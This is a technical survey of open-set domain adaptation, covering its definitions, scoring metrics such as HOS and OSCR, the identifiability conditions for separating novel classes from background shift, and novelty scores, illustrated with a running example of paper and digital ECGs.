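# Detecting novel classes in open-set domain adaptation, with shared and with different feature spaces

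## What open-set domain adaptation is and how its results are scored

Open-set domain adaptation is a classification problem in machine learning. A learner has labelled examples from one setting, the source domain, and has to classify inputs from another, the target domain. The labelled classes look different in the target domain, and some target inputs belong to classes that the labelled examples don't cover. The model should assign each input from a labelled class to that class and mark the rest "unknown". Research on the problem began in 2017, mostly with photographs of everyday objects, but the same problem arises in medicine, text classification and other areas where a model is applied to data that differ from its training data.

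Pham, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation*, use the example of screening for disease with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most labelled ECGs are digital, but paper ECGs remain common worldwide. A hospital that keeps paper ECGs can therefore find plenty of labelled training data, but in a different format. Its paper ECGs will also include rare abnormalities that are missing from the digital data. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the diagnoses in its training data, so it misdiagnoses every patient who has one of these abnormalities.

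The digital collection is the source domain, and the hospital's paper tracings are the target domain. A diagnosis with labelled examples in the digital collection is a known class. An abnormality that occurs in the paper tracings but not in the digital collection is a novel class, even if cardiologists have long recognised it.

### The target distribution and the ways it can shift

Number the known classes 1 to *k* and give all novel classes together the single label *k* + 1. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, write the target distribution over inputs *x* and labels *y* as a mixture:

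$$P_T(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{T,[k]}(x, y) + \alpha\,P_{T,k+1}(x)$$

Here $P_{T,[k]}$ is the distribution of the known-class part of the target data, $P_{T,k+1}$ is the distribution of the novel inputs, and α is the novel share, the fraction of target inputs that belong to novel classes. (Some papers, including Pham and colleagues', use λ for the known share, 1 − α.) The source distribution $P_S$ assigns probability zero to the label *k* + 1. The learner has a labelled sample from $P_S$ and an unlabelled sample from $P_T$, but does not directly observe $P_{T,[k]}$, $P_{T,k+1}$ or α.

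Because the novel classes share one label, two different rare abnormalities both come back as "unknown", and sorting them out is a separate task.

*On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi, 2020) distinguishes a domain gap (the known classes have a different distribution in the target) from a category gap (the target has extra classes). It measures the category gap by openness, $1 - |C_s|/|C_t|$, where $|C_s|$ and $|C_t|$ are the numbers of classes in the source and the target. Unlike α, openness doesn't depend on how many inputs belong to the novel classes. A hospital with ten known diagnoses and eleven novel ones has an openness of 0.52 whether the novel ones make up half of its tracings or one in a thousand.

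The domain gap can take several forms. A shift between two kinds of ECG is meaningful only when their formats are comparable, so we assume for now that the hospital scans its tracings and converts them to the digital collection's signal format.

- Under label shift, the class proportions P(*y*) change while the inputs within each class, P(*x* | *y*), stay as they were: the hospital has more patients with atrial fibrillation, but their tracings look like those in the source data.
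- Under covariate shift, the inputs P(*x*) change while the labelling P(*y* | *x*) stays fixed: the patients are older and their tracings different on average, but any particular tracing would still get the same diagnosis.
- Under conditional shift, P(*x* | *y*) itself changes: scanning distorts the signal, so the same condition produces a different trace.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "background shift" as the general term for any case in which $P_S(x,y) \neq P_{T,[k]}(x,y)$, whatever the cause. One of their examples uses photographs of indoor scenes, with "shopping" and "workplace" as the known classes. Each class has subtypes without their own labels, and the mix of subtypes differs between source and target. Mountains and other outdoor scenes are the novel class.

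The unlabelled target data show only the combined effect of background shift and novel inputs. A tracing may look unfamiliar because of a new scanner or because of a disease missing from the source data, and the mixture formula is not enough to tell which.

### How the definition changed

*Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Panareda Busto and Gall, 2017) introduced the problem. In earlier domain adaptation benchmarks, the source and target contained exactly the same classes. Work on open sets had developed separately, first in face recognition, where a system has to reject impostors who are not in its database, and later in object recognition.

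In the 2017 version, both domains contain unknown classes. Panareda Busto and Gall took Office, a benchmark of 31 object classes in three domains (Amazon product pictures, DSLR photographs and webcam images), and kept ten classes as shared. Classes 11 to 20 in alphabetical order were the unknowns in the source domain, and classes 21 to 31 were the unknowns in the target domain. The training images therefore included some labelled "unknown", but these showed different objects from the unknown ones in the target.

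In their experiments, accuracy fell when unknown classes were added. A linear classifier with no adaptation averaged 87.0% over the six source-target pairs when only the ten shared classes were present, but 65.6% on the same target images of those classes once the unknowns were included. Three existing adaptation methods fell from about 91% to about 75%. The classifier without adaptation never used the target data, so part of the drop must come from having an eleventh label that can be confused with the other ten. Panareda Busto and Gall's own method fell less, from 93.7% to 82.4%. It repeatedly assigns target images to the nearest source class, or sets them aside as outliers, and then learns a linear map that moves the source classes towards the images assigned to them.

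Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, removed the unknown classes from the source data because teaching a model the concept of "unknown" by example requires collecting many varied examples. For the hospital, that would mean a digital archive of ECGs showing everything outside the list of diagnoses. Their version leaves the learner with source examples of known classes only, plus unlabelled target data, which are its only evidence about the novel class. Removing the unknown source examples may matter little. Panareda Busto and Gall had found that including the unknown class made little difference to their method when no target labels were available, because the outlier step already discarded images far from every class.

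This report uses Saito and colleagues' definition, in which the target contains all the source classes and some more. Bucci and colleagues called it the currently accepted definition in 2020. Panareda Busto, Iqbal and Gall (2019) still used the older version, with unknowns in both domains, when they extended the work to video in *Open Set Domain Adaptation for Image and Action Recognition*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) has a looser formal definition, which requires only that the two label sets overlap and are not identical. A score on Office therefore means little without its protocol, since the task is easier when the model is given source examples of "unknown".

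The accepted definition also assumes that α is above zero. *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (2022) lists this assumption among its limitations, because its method fits a mixture with one component for known inputs and another for unknown ones, and so assumes that both exist. Strictly speaking, the definition does not cover a hospital that does not know whether it has any novel cases.

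### What each setting gives the learner

Several related problems have similar names, and methods developed for one are often used for others. The problems differ mainly in what data the learner has and which classes may occur in the target domain.

| Setting | Training data with labels | Unlabelled target data in training | Classes in the target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Source, known classes | No | Known and novel | A novelty score |
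| Open-set recognition | Source, known classes | Usually no (usage varies) | Known and novel; usually no shift in the known ones | A known class or "unknown" |
| Closed-set adaptation | Source | Yes | The source classes | A known class |
| Open-set adaptation | Source, known classes | Yes | All source classes plus novel ones | A known class or "unknown" |
| Universal adaptation | Source | Yes | No assumption: source classes may be missing, novel ones may be present | A shared class or "unknown" |
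| Source-free adaptation | None during adaptation, only a model already trained on the source | Yes | The source classes, or those plus novel ones | Depends on the version |
| Heterogeneous adaptation | Source, often with a few target examples, in different feature spaces | Usually yes | The source classes; plus novel ones in the open-set version | A known class, or also "unknown" |

The entry for open-set recognition covers a disagreement about whether the learner has unlabelled target data. Chaudhari and colleagues write that it does, and that it can adjust its novelty score to those data. Saito and colleagues describe the earlier open-set recognition methods as having no such data. This matters when comparing results, because a method that has processed the hospital's tracings, even without labels, has information that a method trained only on the digital archive lacks.

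Universal adaptation includes open-set adaptation as a special case, so its methods also appear in open-set benchmarks. It also includes partial-set adaptation, the reverse problem, where the target has fewer classes than the source; *From Big to Small* (2022) describes the open-set problem as going "from small to big". Fang and colleagues derived an error bound for open-set adaptation in 2020, but *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that the universal case lacks comparable theory.

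With one known class (*k* = 1), open-set domain adaptation is formally the same problem as positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class and unlabelled data that mixes that class with others. Many methods for detecting novel classes come from positive-unlabelled learning.

Taken literally, the ECG case belongs in the last row of the table. Digital recordings and paper tracings have different variables and dimensions, so we can't compare $P_S(x)$ with $P_T(x)$ until we map both to a common representation. Heterogeneous adaptation can be supervised, with ample labels in both domains; semi-supervised, with a few target labels and unlabelled target data; or unsupervised, with no target labels, which requires specific assumptions about how the domains relate. Pham and colleagues add novel classes to the semi-supervised setting. Their method uses a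 large labelled source set, a small labelled target set that covers only known classes, and a larger unlabelled target set that contains both known and novel inputs. In the hospital, a cardiologist would label a handful of paper tracings for each known diagnosis and leave the rest unlabelled.

### Scores for a model's final answers

A model that returns a known class or "unknown" for every input can fail in three ways. It can confuse two known classes, it can reject a known input, or it can accept a novel one. Two accuracies cover these failures:

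- OS\* is the accuracy on each known class, averaged over the known classes. A known input that the model rejects as "unknown" counts as an error. A rare diagnosis has the same weight as a common one.
- UNK is the fraction of novel inputs for which the model returns "unknown".

Early papers combined the two into a single score, OS, by treating "unknown" as one more class:

$$OS = \frac{k}{k+1}\,OS^* + \frac{1}{k+1}\,UNK$$

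Bucci and colleagues point out what this does. With ten known classes, a model that classifies every known input correctly and never returns "unknown" has an OS of 90.9%, and the more known classes there are, the less UNK counts. They proposed the harmonic mean instead:

$$HOS = \frac{2 \cdot OS^* \cdot UNK}{OS^* + UNK}$$

HOS is zero if either part is zero, and high only if both parts are high. The choice of score can reverse a ranking, as Bucci and colleagues' results on Office show. They reran four methods with the same pretrained image network (ResNet-50). Their own method, ROS, separates known from unknown images by how well a network predicts their rotation. The other three are Saito and colleagues' OSBP and two methods from 2019, STA (Separate to Adapt) and UAN (Universal Adaptation Network). The OS column below follows from the formula with *k* = 10.

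| Method | OS\* (%) | UNK (%) | OS (%) | HOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA (sum variant) | 94.6 | 50.5 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| UAN | 93.4 | 40.3 | 88.6 | 55.1 |
| OSBP | 87.2 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 83.7 |
| ROS | 86.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 85.9 |

HOS here is averaged over six source-target pairs, so it differs slightly from the value computed from the two averages beside it. STA has the highest OS and ROS the lowest, but ROS has the highest HOS, about twenty points above STA's. The two scores differ even more for UAN on Office-Home, a harder benchmark with 25 known and 40 novel classes. UAN averaged 75.2% on the known classes but labelled almost no novel images "unknown", so its OS was about 72% and its HOS 0.1%.

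Plain accuracy, the fraction of all target inputs classified correctly, has a similar weakness, which depends on the novel share. Suppose α = 10% in a set of 1,000 paper tracings, so that 900 show known diagnoses, in classes of equal size, and 100 show novel abnormalities. A model with an OS\* of 80% and a UNK of 50% gets 720 known and 50 novel tracings right, for a plain accuracy of 77%. Its HOS is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 61.5%. The 77% doesn't show that the model gave half of the novel tracings a known diagnosis. A second model that never returned "unknown" and classified 86% of the known tracings correctly would have a slightly higher plain accuracy, 77.4%, but an HOS of zero.

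HOS has since become a common main score. Pham and colleagues also use it, and their method's 47.5% on ECG data suggests that the medical case is hard. But HOS reflects a judgement that known and novel inputs are equally important, whatever α is and however serious each kind of error is. It also measures the model at only one setting of its rejection rule, and a hospital may want a different one.

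### Scores across thresholds

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject those beyond a threshold. Moving the threshold to miss fewer novel inputs causes more false alarms, and vice versa, so researchers also use measures that cover the whole range of thresholds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, whatever share of the inputs is novel. On Office, Bucci and colleagues' rotation score has an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 79.9% for the score STA uses to separate novel inputs from known ones.

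AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are novel, and recall is the fraction of novel inputs that the detector flags. Random scores give an AUPRC of about α, the share of inputs that are novel, so about 0.10 when 10% are novel and 0.01 when 1% are. The same AUPRC can therefore be good on one dataset and poor on another, which matters most when novel inputs are rare.

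Neither measure depends on whether the model tells the known classes apart correctly. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticizes AUROC for this, since it measures only how well a model separates known from unknown. A model could separate novel tracings from known ones perfectly and still give every known tracing the wrong diagnosis.

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) brings both tasks into one curve. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, defined it for a model that gives each known class *c* a probability P(*c* | *x*) and accepts an input if the highest of these reaches a threshold θ. With $D_c$ for the known test inputs, $D_u$ for the novel ones and $\hat{c}$ for the true class of a known input:

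$$CCR(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in D_c : \arg\max_c P(c\,|\,x) = \hat{c} \text{ and } P(\hat{c}\,|\,x) > \theta\}|}{|D_c|}$$

$$FPR(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \in D_u : \max_c P(c\,|\,x) \geq \theta\}|}{|D_u|}$$

The correct classification rate (CCR) is the fraction of known inputs that the model both accepts and classifies correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of novel inputs that it accepts as known. The OSCR curve plots CCR against FPR as the threshold θ varies. At the lowest threshold, where the model accepts everything, CCR equals closed-set accuracy. Elsewhere, including in Chaudhari and colleagues' theory, "false positive" means the opposite error, in which the detector flags a known input as novel.

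If the model rejects inputs by threshold and the known classes are of equal size, CCR equals OS\* and FPR equals 1 − UNK, so each HOS value corresponds to one point on the OSCR curve. The model in the worked example has an FPR of 50% and a CCR of 80%. When the known classes are unequal in size, CCR and OS\* differ, because CCR is calculated over individual inputs and the common diagnoses dominate it.

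Dhamija and colleagues' experiments show why a single operating point may not be enough to compare methods. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and used Devanagari characters as the unknowns, with no shift in the digits themselves. When an ordinary network accepted 10% of the Devanagari characters, it classified 90.1% of the digits correctly. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of the characters, it classified 7.8% of the digits correctly, and at 0.1% it classified none correctly. A network trained with their own loss function, which used handwritten letters as examples of unknown inputs, classified 97.9%, 96.6% and 91.1% of the digits correctly at the same three acceptance rates. The gap between the two networks was about 8 percentage points when they accepted 10% of the unknowns and almost 89 when they accepted 1%.

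Some papers summarize the OSCR curve by its area. *GHOST* (2025) reports the area but warns that it shares many of AUROC's problems, because it combines all thresholds while a working system uses only one. Dhamija and colleagues make the same point about AUPRC with data from an advertising competition, where the algorithm with the largest area was not the best at a precision of 0.8. The area under the OSCR curve is also sometimes undefined. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that some methods give so many inputs a probability of 1 that no threshold produces a low FPR, so the curve does not extend to low FPR values.

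For a hospital, the CCR at an FPR chosen in advance is more useful. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compares its methods this way because a high FPR means the model often mistakes unknown diseases for known ones. *GHOST* also reports the FPR when the CCR is fixed at 95% of the closed-set accuracy. This is the fraction of novel inputs the model accepts as known when it loses only 5% of its correct answers on known inputs.

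## Can a novel class be told apart from a shift in the known classes?

Unlabelled target data cannot answer this question on their own, and a small example shows why. Suppose an input can take only two values, *a* and *b*. All source inputs are at *a*. Half of the target inputs are at *a* and half are at *b*. Two different worlds would produce these data:

- In the first world, *b* is a novel class. Some of the hospital's patients have an abnormality that is missing from the digital archive, and their tracings are the ones at *b*.
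- In the second world, there is no novel class. The tracings at *b* come from patients with a known diagnosis, recorded on a machine that the archive doesn't cover.

The learner has the same source data and target data in both worlds, so its rule treats *b* the same way in both. Returning "unknown" at *b* is right for every such input in the first world and wrong for every one in the second, and returning the known diagnosis does the reverse. Either way, the rule misclassifies half of the target data in one of the worlds. Choosing at random between the two answers only spreads the errors over both worlds. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only confirms that half of the target inputs are at *b*.

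The novel share α is 50% in the first world and zero in the second, so a learner who knew α could tell them apart. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) gives an example where knowing α is not enough. The source data come from a distribution *P*, and the target data are half from *Q* and half from *D*. In one problem *Q* is known and *D* is novel, and in the other *Q* is novel and *D* is known. Both problems have α = 0.5 and the same data. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of the target inputs in one problem is wrong on 1 − ε in the other, so every algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% on one of them. Each problem has a classifier that makes no mistakes, but the learner can't know which of the two to use.

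### Two assumptions that remove the ambiguity

The usual way out is to assume something about which inputs each distribution can produce. The set of inputs that a distribution can produce is its support. Chaudhari and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Support overlap:** every known-class input that is possible in the target domain is also possible in the source domain, or $\mathrm{Supp}(P_{T,[k]}) \subseteq \mathrm{Supp}(P_S)$. Frequencies may change freely. A kind of tracing that makes up one in ten thousand of the archive may make up half of the hospital's.
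- **Separability:** some available classifier divides novel from known inputs without error. "Available" means that it belongs to the family of models *H* from which the learner chooses, so a problem may be separable for a deep network and not for a linear classifier.

For separability to do its job, "known inputs" has to include those in the source data as well as those in the target. Wald and Saria state this directly, as the requirement that the novel class and the source have no inputs in common. (They use "separability" for this requirement and support overlap together.)

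With unlimited data, the two assumptions identify the novel class in four steps:

1. The learner knows $P_S(x)$ and $P_T(x)$ exactly, and therefore knows the source's support. Call it *A*.
2. By support overlap, the known-class part of the target lies entirely inside *A*, so $P_{T,[k]}(A) = 1$.
3. By separability, novel inputs never fall inside *A*, so $P_{T,k+1}(A) = 0$.
4. The mixture formula then gives $P_T(A) = (1-\alpha)\cdot 1 + \alpha \cdot 0 = 1 - \alpha$.

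The novel class is therefore the part of the target outside the source's support, and α is its share of the target. If 92% of the hospital's tracings are of kinds the archive could contain, the other 8% are novel.

Both assumptions hold in the first of the two worlds above. The second violates support overlap, because a known diagnosis produces *b* in the target but never in the source. The learner therefore rules out the second world by assumption rather than from evidence.

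The same formula shows the errors that occur when only one assumption holds. If the novel class shares some inputs with the source, the fraction of the target outside *A* is smaller than α, and the rule misses the novel inputs inside *A*. If some known-class target inputs lie outside *A*, that fraction is larger than α, and the rule labels those inputs as novel. When both assumptions fail, the two errors can cancel in the estimate of α, but the rule still misclassifies individual patients.

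Chaudhari and colleagues point out that neither assumption requires the known classes to be separable from each other. The assumptions also do not guarantee a correct diagnosis. If the relation between tracings and known diagnoses has changed, a model can correctly accept a tracing as known and still give it the wrong label. Chaudhari and colleagues leave that problem to existing theory on domain adaptation.

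Finite data raise a further difficulty. Two real ECGs are almost never identical, so a finite archive does not show exactly where the source's support ends. An input that the archive lacks may be impossible in the source domain or merely rare. Wald and Saria, in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, replace support overlap with a condition that they call Scarcity of Unicorns, which limits how common a rare source event can become among the known-class target inputs. For a chosen rarity level β and tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$, it requires

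$$\sup_{g \in H:\; P_S(g=1) \leq \beta} 2\,\bigl|P_S(g=1) - P_{T,[k]}(g=1)\bigr| \leq \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

Here *g* is any pattern that a classifier in *H* can pick out and that occurs in at most a fraction β of the source. With β = 1% and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ = 0.04, a pattern found in 1% of the archive may occur in at most 3% of the hospital's known-class tracings. Support overlap implies the special case in which β and $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ are both zero.

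Under this condition, Wald and Saria give a finite-sample bound on how much worse their learned classifier can be than the best one in *H*. The bound includes a term of $4\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ that more data do not reduce. In the example this term is 0.16, which is large when the novel share is a few per cent.

### When only the class proportions change

Stronger knowledge about the background shift allows weaker assumptions about the novel class. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study label shift, where each known class looks the same in both domains and only its frequency changes. If $\pi_j$ is the share of known class *j* in the target, the target distribution is

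$$P_T(x) = \pi_1\,P_S(x\,|\,y=1) + \dots + \pi_k\,P_S(x\,|\,y=k) + \alpha\,P_{T,k+1}(x)$$

The labelled source data give every $P_S(x\,|\,y=j)$, and the unlabelled target data give $P_T(x)$. If the learner can determine the class proportions $\pi_j$, it can subtract the known classes from the target distribution, leaving the novel class. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input is novel.

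Garg and colleagues prove that a condition called strong positivity makes the proportions recoverable. It requires each known class to have some inputs that only that class produces, which neither the other known classes nor the novel class ever does. (Formally, there is a set of inputs on which the novel class has probability zero and the matrix of values $P_S(x\,|\,y)$ is diagonal and of full rank.) To find the proportion of class *j*, divide the target distribution by that class's distribution:

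$$\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x\,|\,y=j)} = \pi_j + \frac{\text{contribution of all other classes at } x}{P_S(x\,|\,y=j)}$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero on inputs that belong only to class *j*. The smallest value of the ratio is therefore the proportion of class *j* in the target.

Suppose, for example, that there are three kinds of tracing, *u*, *v* and *w*, and two known diagnoses:

| Tracing | Share of diagnosis 1 (source) | Share of diagnosis 2 (source) | Share of all target tracings |
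|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *v* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| *w* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

For diagnosis 1, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 at *u* and 0.60/0.5 = 1.2 at *w*. The smaller ratio gives the 50% share of target patients with diagnosis 1. For diagnosis 2, the smallest ratio is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, so 30% have diagnosis 2 and the remaining 20% belong to the novel class. At *w*, where 0.60 of the target tracings fall, the known diagnoses account for 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 and the novel class accounts for the remaining 0.20.

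In this example the novel class lies entirely inside the source's support, so a rule that looked only for tracings outside the support would have put α at zero. The data determine α and the most accurate classifier, but that can be of little use for an individual patient. A tracing at *w* has a 42% chance of being diagnosis 1 and a 33% chance of being novel, so the most accurate classifier labels it diagnosis 1 and never returns "unknown".

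Strong positivity is a weaker requirement on the novel class than separability, but a stronger one on the known classes, because each known class must have some inputs that no other class produces. Neither condition implies the other. Garg and colleagues show that separability also suffices under label shift, provided that the known-class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others.

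The conditions can't be relaxed much further. Garg and colleagues prove that weak positivity is necessary whenever every class occurs in the target. It requires only that the known-class distributions be linearly independent in some region free of novel inputs, but the learner doesn't know where that region is. Garg and colleagues construct a case with five possible inputs and two known classes in which the same data fit a novel share of either 40% or 31%. Each solution has its own region free of novel inputs, and the data can't be used to distinguish between them.

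### Why strong positivity fails under general background shift

The method of smallest ratios assumes that each known class looks the same in both domains. Without this assumption, strong positivity is not enough. Chaudhari and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that for every algorithm, there is a problem that satisfies strong positivity and that some classifier solves without error, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least 0.5.

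The proof uses four possible inputs, two known classes and a small number ε. It compares two problems, A and B, with the same source distribution and α = 0.5:

| Input | Share of class 1 (source) | Share of class 2 (source) | Share of all target inputs | In problem A | In problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 | absent | absent |
| 2 | 0 | 1 − ε | 0 | absent | absent |
| 3 | 0 | ε | 0.5 | known | novel |
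| 4 | ε | 0 | 0.5 | novel | known |

Strong positivity holds in both problems, because only class 1 produces input 1 and only class 2 produces input 2. Each problem also has a classifier that makes no mistakes on the target, which flags input 4 in problem A and input 3 in problem B. But the source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both problems. An algorithm that is wrong on a fraction δ of the target inputs in one problem is wrong on 1 − δ in the other, so its expected error is at least 0.5 on at least one of them.

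This is the two-world example again, except that the disputed inputs do occur in the source. Support overlap therefore holds, but separability in its full sense fails. Class 1 sometimes produces input 4, so the classifier that is perfect on the target in problem A also flags source inputs. The inputs that made strong positivity useful under label shift no longer occur in the target at all. Here, the method of smallest ratios would give both known classes a share of zero and label everything novel, although half of the target inputs are known.

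The lemma is a worst-case result, and the shift in its proof is extreme. With ε = 1%, inputs 3 and 4 together make up 1% of the source and all of the target. Wald and Saria's condition with β = 1% excludes both problems, because in each one an input that made up less than 1% of the source makes up all of the known-class target data. The lemma still shows that a guarantee proved for label shift does not carry over to other kinds of background shift, however much data the learner has.

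### Learning without any target data

In out-of-distribution detection, the learner has no target data. Separate theoretical work studies when this problem can be solved, using the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this framework, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, gets close to the lowest achievable error with high probability.

Wald and Saria summarize a 2022 paper by Fang and others as showing that such guarantees are often impossible without restrictive assumptions linking the family of models to the target distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a condition that any learnable problem must meet and use it to prove impossibility theorems for several scenarios. They add that some conditions of these theorems may not hold in practice.

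Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every problem considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the sample size may vary from problem to problem. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for the learnable cases.

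That does not weaken Lemma 1, because non-uniform learnability relaxes the demand on the amount of data, and the two problems in the lemma produce the same data at every sample size. A learner without target data also faces a different obstacle, since it has to decide in advance about inputs it has never encountered. In the two-world example, it wouldn't know that *b* was going to occur. Unlabelled target data remove that obstacle, which is why Wald and Saria can drop the assumptions about the family of models. But the learner still can't tell from those data whether *b* is a new disease or a new machine.

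### Judging the assumptions on real data

Support overlap requires that the source domain could have produced the target's known-class inputs, even if only rarely. This is plausible when the same equipment records the same kinds of patient in different proportions. It fails on the standard image benchmarks. Garg and colleagues list Office-31, Office-Home, DomainNet and WILDS as datasets that violate it. A collection of product pictures would not contain a webcam photograph of a mug, so under the four-step argument, every webcam image would be labelled novel. Some methods still score well on Office, as shown in the previous section. They rely on the looser assumption that objects of one class resemble each other across domains, so they have no guarantee of working. For unconverted paper and digital ECGs, support overlap is meaningful only in a common representation.

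Wald and Saria suggest a way to quantify the risk, using data from a second hospital that are believed to contain no novel groups. They would train a classifier to flag as much of those data as possible while flagging at most a fraction β of the source. The more it can flag, the more common rare source events become when the hospital changes. The result is useful for the first hospital only if we assume that its own shift is no larger. A few labels give more direct evidence. In the two-world example, a cardiologist can tell the two worlds apart by reading one tracing from *b*.

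One test of separability is whether an expert with only the recorded variables could tell novel cases from known ones. An expert probably could not do this with the intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. Wald and Saria treated one condition at a time as the novel class and trained a classifier with the true labels, but its accuracy was far from perfect. They attribute this to clinicians having used information that the recorded vital signs and laboratory results leave out. The same experiment on gene-expression data, with a cell type as the novel class, gave a nearly perfect classifier.

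Chaudhari and colleagues ran a similar check and treated an AUROC and AUPRC above 0.98 as ideal. Amazon product reviews, with an unseen product category as the novel class, did not reach that level. Their detection method, CoLOR, still outperformed the methods they compared it with on these reviews, so a moderate violation does not necessarily make detection fail. The check needs labelled cases of the novel class, so a hospital would have to run it on a known diagnosis that it treats as novel. A good result would not show that the next unfamiliar disease is equally distinct.

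Strong positivity is sufficient only under label shift, so there are two conditions to check. First, each known class must have some cases that could not come from any other class. A residual category such as "non-specific abnormality" would probably not meet this condition, since any tracing in it might also come from a patient with some other diagnosis. Second, the known classes must have changed only in their proportions.

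The COVID-19 pandemic, Wald and Saria's motivating case, shows how that second requirement fails. A Michigan hospital's sepsis-warning model began to raise too many alarms when COVID-19 patients arrived. The hospital could not filter these patients out because they had no diagnosis on arrival, and it eventually switched the model off. The mix of other patients also changed, as only urgent cases came in at first and people later returned for long-term care and planned surgery. Support overlap may well have held, since the hospital had treated all these kinds of patient before. Label shift would hold only if the known classes were fine enough to capture every such group. The mix of patients in a broad class such as "no sepsis" changes from month to month, so its inputs change too.

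## Scoring inputs for novelty and setting the threshold

The simplest detectors can be built without data from the target domain. A hospital takes a classifier trained on the digital archive, computes a score for each new tracing from the classifier's internal values, and returns "unknown" if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. This method relies on the assumption that novel inputs get unusual scores and known inputs, even shifted ones, do not. That assumption is different from support overlap and separability, which these detectors don't check.

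### Six scores

A neural classifier turns an input *x* into a representation *z*, a vector of features, and computes one number per known class from it, the logit $\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\ell_j}}$$

| Score | Formula | Suggests a novel input when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_c p_c$ | low |
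| Entropy | $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | high |
| Maximum logit | $\max_c \ell_c$ | low |
| Distance to class centres | $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$ | high |
| Reciprocal points (ARPL) | $\max_c d(z, r_c)$ | low |
| One-vs-all classifiers (OVANet) | $q_{\hat{c}}(x)$ | low |

The distance score uses the squared Mahalanobis distance. Here, $\mu_c$ is the average representation of the source examples of class *c*, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which makes a given distance count for less in directions where the source data vary a lot.

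ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning) learns a point $r_c$ for each class that represents everything outside that class. The further an input is from $r_c$, the more probable class *c* becomes, and an input close to all the reciprocal points probably belongs to none of the classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe this distance, *d*, as the sum of a Euclidean and a cosine distance. A variant, ARPL+CS, also trains on generated "confusing samples" that stand in for novel inputs.

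OVANet, a universal adaptation method from 2021, adds a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class. Its output $q_c(x)$ is the probability that *x* belongs to class *c* and not to anything else. For a source example with label *y*, training minimizes

$$-\log q_y(x) - \min_{j \neq y} \log\bigl(1 - q_j(x)\bigr)$$

The second term uses only the wrong class with the highest probability, so each boundary lies close to the most similar other class. At test time an ordinary classifier picks the class $\hat{c}$, and OVANet rejects the input if $q_{\hat{c}}(x)$ is below 0.5. The probabilities $q_c$ don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low at once. (The full method also trains on unlabelled target data, but the one-vs-all classifiers can be trained without them.)

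Three of the scores are easy to compute by hand for a network with two features and two known diagnoses. The first feature is the logit for diagnosis 1, and the second is the logit for diagnosis 2. The class centres are (6, 1) and (1, 6), and Σ is the identity matrix.

| Score | Known tracing, *z* = (5, 2) | Novel tracing, *z* = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 3 |
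| Squared distance to the nearest centre | 2 | 10 |

MSP and entropy are the same for both tracings, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the difference is 3 in both cases. The maximum logit and the distance do separate the tracings.

The maximum logit detects the novel tracing here because that tracing has small feature values. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) similarly found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that the representations of novel images tend to have a smaller magnitude than those of known ones. But a novel tracing can also have large feature values. One at (9, 6) would again have the same MSP, and its maximum logit of 9 would be well above the known tracing's, so only its squared distance of 34 would show that it is novel.

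### Why a classifier can be confident about a novel input

Softmax divides all of the probability among the known classes, so a novel tracing that looks even slightly more like diagnosis 1 than diagnosis 2 can get a high probability of diagnosis 1.

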